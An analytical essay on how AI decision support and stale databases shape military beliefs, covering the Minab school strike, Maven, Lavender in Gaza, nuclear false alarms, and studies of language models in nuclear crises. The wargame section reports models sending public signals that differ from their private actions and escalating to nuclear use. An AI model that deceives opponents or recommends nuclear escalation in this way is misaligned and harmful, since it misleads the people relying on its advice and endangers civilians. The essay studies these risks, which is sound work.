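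Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for how officials verify the output. The lack of a common standard is a weakness, but using a variety of tools could make false corroboration less likely, because different models may make different mistakes. However, if many internal tools are copies of commercial ones, as the former official said, two tools with different names may contain the same model.

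Trusting AI too much can make the overlap worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that AI could help leaders consider more options, but that overconfidence in it could lead them to converge on its view. An analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues consider all-knowing. If the analyst at the second agency sees something odd in his photograph but defers to the model, his report will agree with the first one, and the commander won't learn of his doubt.

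Treating every agreement as false corroboration would also be a mistake. If two reports are independent and a commander dismisses one as a copy, she will put the chance that the cargo is dangerous at 9% when it should be 50%, and may let a dangerous cargo through. To judge how much a second report adds, she needs to know what evidence each team examined, whether either had read the other's conclusion, and which model each used.

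## Outdated records and fast targeting

Two teams can work independently, with different photographs and different software, and both be wrong because the photographs are old. Likewise, an AI decision support system may read and combine every record correctly and still propose a school as a target, because the records date from when the building belonged to a naval base. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a school in the southern city of Minab that US records still listed as a military site.

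### How a correct record goes out of date

A database entry describes a place as it was on the day somebody looked at it. Suppose an analyst correctly labels 1,000 buildings as military, and 1% of those still in military use turn civilian each year. If nobody updates the labels, about 96 of them are wrong after ten years. Any that the analyst marked "high confidence" are still marked that way. Software that ranks the buildings can't identify the wrong labels without newer information.

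Putting a date on the screen helps only if it shows when the target was last observed. A record may carry the dates when somebody created it, when an officer last approved it and when a satellite took the picture behind it. If an officer renews the approval every January without asking for a new picture, the record gets a recent date but keeps the old information. A commander who reads "reviewed January 2026" could reasonably think that someone had looked at the building that month.

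Records about buildings are easy to neglect because buildings don't move. A missile launcher may drive off overnight, so its position from last year is clearly unreliable. A building's coordinates stay correct for decades, so a missile aimed at them will still hit the building after its occupants have changed.

### The school at Minab

In 2013 the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, stood in one compound. Satellite images described in a CNN report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026), show that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, lists other changes visible from above. The watchtowers were gone, a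 sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The United States therefore had information that would probably have spared the school, but stored it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

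The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is more automated but years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both. Straight Arrow News, summarising a CNN report from July, says that the old intelligence on Iranian targets came from both systems, so evidently records in the newer one can be out of date too.

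A more recent picture might not have been enough. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and the play area were already there. Staff also reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the database. Having someone re-examine the old picture, preferably before reading the label, may have been more useful than getting a new one.

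The DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building as a military target when the agency passed it to US Central Command. Officers there created the coordinates and were responsible for checking what they received. Where DIA data is old, intelligence staff should update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Barnes and colleagues say the record may have been neglected for so long because the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a top priority.

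### Warnings and the shortage of time

Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged information that needed re-verifying, but senior commanders set them aside, according to three CNN sources cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). "It was obviously old info," one source said. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing a launcher, but it does little to protect civilians who have moved into an old military building.

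Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. If the sources are right, the commanders were only partly deceived. They apparently believed, falsely, that this building was military, and correcting that belief would presumably have changed the order. But they also knew they were relying on old records, some of which were likely to be wrong, and chose to accept that risk.

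A warning attached to hundreds of records is easy to dismiss. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carry the same alert, and 20 of the 600 are now civilian. A commander can infer from the alert that a marked target has about a 3% chance of being civilian, but she can't tell which 20 are. Rechecking all 600 at two hours each would take 50 analysts two 12-hour days. She could delay the attack, leave the marked targets off the first day's list, or strike them all and hit about 20 civilian sites. Striking them all is the easiest choice when she is under pressure to produce targets, because the harm appears only afterwards.

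US planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, according to officials in a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation relayed by The New Indian Express. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. However, nobody had to decide within minutes, as a president might have to if missiles were on their way. The United States and Israel began this war, so they largely set the deadline themselves.

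Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

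### The dead

The missiles struck at about 11:15 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had begun, but many parents had half an hour's notice or less, and children were still waiting for them. At least two missiles hit, according to Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in conflicts.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, while Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN, reported 168 children and 14 teachers. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, counting 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, also reports 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).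 Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

The prosecutor said that his figure replaced an earlier total of 168, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also gives 168 as the total. The report of 168 children plus 14 teachers may therefore have come from someone mistaking the total death toll for the number of children killed. Airwars's count looks the most reliable, since its researchers compared dozens of sources and attached a name to each death. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

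### The dispute over Maven

In the Iran campaign, the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). If the official database lists a site as an IRGC facility, the site enters Maven under that description, and Maven connects it with other data and helps rank it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then review the proposed target. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

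Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Neither account says that Claude or Maven first proposed the school as a target, and no public evidence shows that AI independently decided to attack it.

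In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Their explanation is plausible, because outdated records have led commanders to bomb the wrong building without AI before. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

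By September, Pentagon investigators reportedly saw a larger role for AI in the strike. Bloomberg's sources said excessive reliance on it had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Central Command staff had relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

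These positions conflict less than they seem to. The officials who spoke in March were right about the source of the error, because people wrote the false label and other people failed to carry over the 2019 correction. Palantir may also be right that Maven did everything it was built to do. But if staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence and Palantir had never promised that it would, each side could assume that the other was checking. Staff would then have made an error of omission, failing to recheck the intelligence because no alert prompted them to.

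Having more people approve the target added little protection if they all relied on the same record. Suppose five reviewers examine a proposal, and each has an even chance of catching a wrong label. If they look at separate evidence, the error gets past all five about 3% of the time. If they all consult the same database entry, and there is an even chance that it contains a clue that exposes the error, the error gets through half the time, and adding reviewers doesn't help. Bloomberg reported that confidence in the site's military classification remained high at every stage.

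That high confidence is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of warnings that the records were old. The commanders who assembled the list may have seen the warnings while the later reviewers did not, or the reviewers may have seen them too and assumed that Maven would have found any serious problem. AI's share of the blame depends heavily on which of these happened, and the reports of high confidence and of the warnings both come from unnamed officials.

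Maven's speed may also have contributed. If planners could not have prepared 1,000 targets in a few days without Maven, they might have attacked fewer sites at first and spent longer on each. Or they might have used the same outdated list and checked it even less. To determine which, an investigator would need to know how many targets the staff could have prepared by hand and whether anyone skipped a check because Maven was in use. The Pentagon has not published either piece of information.

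### An unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what an attack hit, had pointed to American responsibility. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it.

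Hegseth had announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead that investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The general's findings reached Central Command in April. The official said the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Cohen's sources complained that Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could read it. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used those lessons to avoid repeating the mistake.

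In May, Cooper told a Senate committee that there was one active civilian casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*). When asked about a New York Times report that had verified damage to 22 schools, he said that the Pentagon had not investigated those claims. Investigating one case can reveal at most one mistake, so these figures do not establish an error rate of one in 13,629, and the military cannot learn from them how often its targeting records are wrong.

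Officials told Bloomberg in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. The report does not appear to have come out since. Trump, who at first blamed Iran for the strike, has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report.

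### Civilian-harm staff and the changes since

The Pentagon had specialists who assessed who might be living or working near a target. About 200 people worked on reducing civilian harm, and the Trump administration eliminated around 90% of that work, according to former staff interviewed by ProPublica. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

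Nobody can say whether a full team would have saved the school. If reviewers had three 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, a team of ten could have spent about 22 minutes on each target, compared with about two minutes for one person. Noticing a playground in a recent photograph takes only a few minutes, so the team would have had a reasonable chance of saving the school if planners had shown it the list and listened to what it found.

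Central Command has since refilled a few of the posts, Straight Arrow News reports. In October the command held a symposium on civilian harm with technical experts and foreign allies, and Cooper has told Congress that it is working to improve its protection of civilians. Neither Central Command nor the Pentagon has publicly described a new rule requiring old records to be rechecked before a strike.

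The most specific change is to Maven's software. According to The New Indian Express, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. These might catch some errors like the one at Minab, but only if Maven has access to the contrary evidence. If the tool that held the 2019 note is still not linked to the targeting system, the new functions would miss a similar note today. No one has publicly reported whether the two are now linked.

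Some targeting experts want target records automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. This would have had a fair chance of working at Minab, where the play area had been visible on Google Earth for years. But an enemy could abuse the check, for instance by listing a real command post online as a clinic, so a mismatch should only be a reason to look more closely.

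### Lavender in Gaza

At Minab, software passed on a label that people had written, but in Gaza the Israeli military reportedly used software to produce the labels. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes this system based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war that began in October 2023.

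Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them, after which the army approved wide use of its lists. The 10% error rate depends on how loosely the staff defined a militant. If it held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. It is unknown how many of them the army attacked. But strikes often hit suspects at home with their families, so an error on this scale could cause mass civilian deaths through many separate orders.

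One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check would catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake but not wrongly marked men, even if reviewers spent ten minutes on each name.

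Old information also seems to have caused some of Lavender's errors. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender could mark someone who was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A separate tracking system alerted officers when a suspect entered his home, but hours might pass before the bomb fell. One officer recalled attacks that killed a target's family after he had left the house. In these cases the alert had been correct when it appeared.

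The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The six officers' accounts are substantial evidence because they are similar and often self-incriminating, though the officers may have seen only some units or some weeks of the war. Both sides could be accurate, since the military described what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. Israel has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one, which would help settle the matter.

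If the officers are right, approval failed differently in the two places. At Minab, specialists from several professions apparently approved the target because they trusted a label that none of them had tested. In Gaza, the army had tested the labels and used them even though it knew that about one in ten was wrong. Its commanders could know how unreliable the list was and still hold a false belief about a particular man on it. The officer with 20 seconds could not have corrected that belief, because he only had time to check that the target was male.

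## False warnings and nuclear decisions

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have a few minutes to spot a mistake, while the officers who prepared targets for the first day of the Iran war had a few days to notice that a record was old. Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. In the best-known cases, people discovered the mistake by comparing the warning with something they knew from another source. AI could improve warning systems, but it could also change what leaders already believe when a warning arrives.

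### How a warning reaches a leader

Warning of a nuclear attack starts with satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later. In the United States, computers combine these signals at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attack. Officers there judge whether the signals are real and hold a conference call with the Pentagon's command centre and the command that controls the nuclear forces. If the threat still looks serious, aides tell the president's advisers and then the president.

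According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, satellites in the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union. A launch from a submarine off the American coast might leave only three to seven minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

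Recent estimates of the time available are not much longer. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, says a country that launches on warning may have less than 20 minutes. The defence writer Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, gives 15 to 30 minutes for verifying an attack and choosing a response. He adds that new hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than 10 minutes.

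### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It appeared at several headquarters at once, so it did not look like a local fault.

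The attack looked realistic because it came from software designed to simulate a Soviet attack. The software was meant for testing NORAD's computers, but it had somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, although newspapers had blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The headquarters were all seeing the same false data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

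Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach an assessment. That is longer than Brzezinski thought the president would have.

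Seven months later, a failed 46-cent chip caused a cruder false warning. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missile launches, normally 000. On 3 June 1980, the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers on the displays seemed random and did not fit a recognisable pattern of attack, and the sensors again showed nothing unusual.

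Three days later there was another false warning, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records. According to a Senate report, NORAD had been running the computers to find the fault. In both years the sensors were right, and the error arose in the computers between the sensors and the people who received the warnings.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounts in his memoirs that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

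The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because another National Security Archive collection quotes Odom as saying he monitored that night's conference call.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but he trusted "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less confident. He argued that the alarms could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. During a test, the satellites would have detected a real launch, so the check that exposed the false alarm might have seemed to confirm it.

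### Petrov and the five missiles

Sometimes the sensor itself causes the error. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a missile from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive.

In the most famous case, in September 1983, a new Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) says the system had misread sunlight passing through clouds. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

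Petrov relied on general knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin. That knowledge helped because the false attack was small. If his screen had shown 1,400 missiles, as the American screens did in 1979, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the warning.

The wording on his display made the warning harder to doubt. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the display read "launch" and "missile strike", although the sensor had measured only a flash of light. This wording presented a conclusion as a measurement, whereas an officer who reads "flash" may ask what else could have caused one.

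A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). An officer who expected an attack that autumn might have been more likely to believe a warning of five missiles.

### Why the same alarm can mean 9% or 91%

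As with the reports about ships' cargoes, how far to believe an alarm depends partly on the base rate, which here is the chance of an attack before taking the alarm into account. Imagine a sensor that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without an attack. The chance of an attack on any given night might be 1 in 10,000 in a fairly quiet period and 1 in 100 in a severe crisis. These numbers are invented for illustration.

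| Chance of attack before the alarm | Attacks in a million nights | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

In both rows, the sensor is equally accurate and an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990. The results differ only because the base rates differ.

The base rate also affects how much a second sensor reassures leaders. If an independent sensor of the same quality shows nothing, the chance of attack in the quiet period falls from 9% to about 0.1%. In the crisis, it falls from 91% to about 9%. A president could reasonably dismiss a risk of 1 in 1,000, but a 1 in 11 risk that missiles are about to land is still terrifying. If leaders already expected war, the check that ended the false alarm of 1979 might not convince them that a warning was false.

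An AI decision support system could contribute to a nuclear war even if it were not connected to the warning system. Suppose an assessment of the enemy's intentions, written with the help of AI, wrongly raises the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Few officials would object, because a 99% chance of no attack sounds reassuring. The mistake would matter only if a sensor misread sunlight as a missile, when officials would be more likely to believe the false warning. Testing the sensor would not reveal the mistake, because the sensor's accuracy would not have changed.

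A mistaken assessment could also lead commanders to dismiss a real alarm. If it put the chance of attack at one in a million, the alarm would seem about 99.9% likely to be false.

Such assessments depend on strategic warning, which is intelligence that an enemy is about to attack, based on signs such as the dispersal of its nuclear forces. The National Security Archive notes that it is uncertain whether anyone would detect these signs or interpret them properly. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, there is no real data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear attack. A country that readies its missiles for launch because it fears losing them in an attack may look just like one preparing to strike first. An AI system could easily describe a frightened enemy as an aggressive one, and a convincing deepfake could make that error more likely.

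### False confidence from outside the nuclear system

Shanahan argues in a piece published by the Arms Control Association that AI in and around nuclear command systems may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, information into them.

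Even if everyone kept AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), it could still affect much of the information that reaches a leader. For example, image-recognition software used outside NC3 might count 12 missile launchers leaving a base when four of them are fuel trucks. A language model that summarises the day's reports then writes that the enemy "is dispersing its nuclear forces". An analyst who reads the count and the summary raises his estimate of the chance of attack, and planners use that estimate to choose which options the president will see.

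Shanahan fears this kind of compounding failure. He also wrote in September 2025 that current language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tests, so that judgment may already be too harsh. But his concern that leaders won't know where AI has shaped their information applies however good the models are.

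Experts disagree about how much AI is already in the nuclear system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, says the United States uses "classic" AI to combine data for early warning. Classic AI follows rules that people wrote, while machine learning finds patterns in data. Shanahan knew of no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3, but he may define AI more narrowly. Under the broader definition, even some of NORAD's software from 1979 might count as AI.

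AI may also give leaders false beliefs about the balance of forces. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and might be tempted to strike first. A mistaken belief that AI can do this would create the same temptation. Participants in the workshop also feared that states might wrongly assume their rivals had linked automated launches to early warning.

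### The case for AI in early warning

Some former officials think keeping AI out of NC3 would be a mistake. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, says AI has to be used throughout the system because it will greatly improve early warning and detection, though he would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, adds that faster detection could give a president more time and information to decide whether to respond at once or wait out the attack. Messmer also thinks extra time could reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

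Machine learning is well suited to detecting missiles. Missile tests and space launches supply many examples of real rocket plumes, and satellites record sunlight on clouds every day. Software trained on both might have told them apart, so that Petrov would not have had to decide whether the warning was real. There are no equivalent examples of a country preparing a nuclear attack, so the case for AI is much stronger for detecting missiles than for judging intentions.

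The benefit could be large. If AI cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.01%, a million quiet nights would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. About half of all alarms would then be real, compared with 9% before. But officers would also have better reason to believe each alarm, so they might be less likely to doubt a false one as Petrov did.

Some improvements do not require AI. A simple program that compared the missiles on NORAD's displays with those its sensors were reporting would probably have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that governments could also gain time by changing doctrine, for example by deciding not to launch on warning. They worried that AI might shorten the time available, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions.

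### Whether leaders would defer to a machine

Singer thinks that fears about AI making nuclear decisions are misplaced. He argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to give up the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. He also argues that the public would object, citing a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

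Singer believes authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share such power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

These arguments are persuasive about a leader who knowingly asks a machine what to do, but a leader who rejects a machine's advice can still depend on its information. Brzezinski demanded confirmation and made up his own mind, yet he came within a minute of telling the president about an attack that did not exist, because the facts he was weighing came from NORAD's computers. The troops who prepared to board the Chinese ship were likewise acting on an intelligence report, and had no reason to think they were relying on a chatbot.

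Public distrust of AI offers little protection when nobody knows that AI was involved. Singer agrees with much of this. He argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war through misperception, and says that deepfakes and other AI-driven disinformation have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He disagrees mainly with those who focus on the risk of AI launching nuclear weapons itself. Pledges to keep humans in control of the weapons address that risk, but they do little to protect those humans from false beliefs.

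### Simulated crises with language models

Singer was responding partly to headlines about an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

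Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's choices before making its own. Payne also included random accidents that sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

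At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This figure is a share of games, not of decisions, although Singer's article describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games would include at least one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option that an accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Time pressure made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

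The game's design probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders had a high tolerance for risk. He cautions that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

The models' predictions may be more relevant to intelligence work than their attacks. The models often predicted an opponent's next move well, but they could fail badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. An AI system that had correctly assessed an enemy for weeks could make a similar mistake on the day the enemy changed its behaviour, when commanders had already come to trust the system because of its record.

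A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every version five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

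Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. The models recommended threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use or threats in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrine rather than bias.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Even with only a 2% chance of nuclear use at each of 31 independent decisions, about 47% of games would include at least one use. Payne's models also faced an opponent trying to beat them, while those in the benchmark answered a single multiple-choice question with nothing to win or lose. The studies used mostly different models, and developers have since released newer ones.

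Both studies test the models, not leaders who receive advice from them, so the results cannot show whether AI advice would make a leader more likely to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not say whether their models were more aggressive than human experts.

However, repeating a question often produced different advice. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would get one of these answers, with a reason attached, and could pass it on without knowing that the model might give the opposite advice if asked again.

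## Whether AI makes military beliefs more or less accurate

AI's effect on the accuracy of commanders' beliefs should be judged against what the same people would have believed without it. A list of AI's mistakes doesn't show that it makes those beliefs worse, because human advisers also contradict one another, and commanders held disastrous false beliefs long before AI. A system that is wrong one time in ten may be an improvement if the staff using it were wrong one time in five without it.

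### Three false beliefs from before AI

When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time, the ship's computers had the plane's correct altitude. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes data from the ship's recordings, which show the plane climbing through about 12,900 feet as the first missile left. Several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet. A sailor tracking the plane had repeatedly called out that it was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, because he trusted the people reporting.

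A program that compared spoken reports with the radar track could have shown the captain that the plane was climbing. Even an arrow on his large display might have helped, since it did not show altitude. The investigators thought that if he had relied on the ship's system alone, he "might not have engaged". His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified plane was still approaching during a gun battle and not answering warnings.

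The crew also believed the plane was an F-14 fighter, apparently because they had picked up a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft at the same airfield. Software that combined signals automatically could have made the same mistake more quickly.

Several errors besides an outdated map contributed to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. CIA director George Tenet's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) explains that an officer located the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions, and was wrong by about 300 metres. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located it. Later reviewers checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had already entered the same target information there. Every database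 that listed the embassy placed it at its old address, four miles away.

AI might have found the contradiction. A 1997 intelligence report gave the embassy's correct address, but nobody had copied it into the databases. A language model could have found that report in seconds if somebody had set it to search for other occupants of every proposed target. But Tenet said that nobody was looking for the embassy. A system limited to the official databases would have repeated their error.

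One intelligence officer did remember that the arms agency stood a block away from the building that was bombed, and he telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He didn't know then that the building was on the target list, and by the time he found out, the aircraft were already on their way. Software might have alerted him sooner that the building he was asking about was a target, though it could not have searched his memory for the agency's location.

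In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. American agencies also kept using reports from a second source after the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that he was a fabricator. Software that attached such a warning to every report drawing on the same source would have helped.

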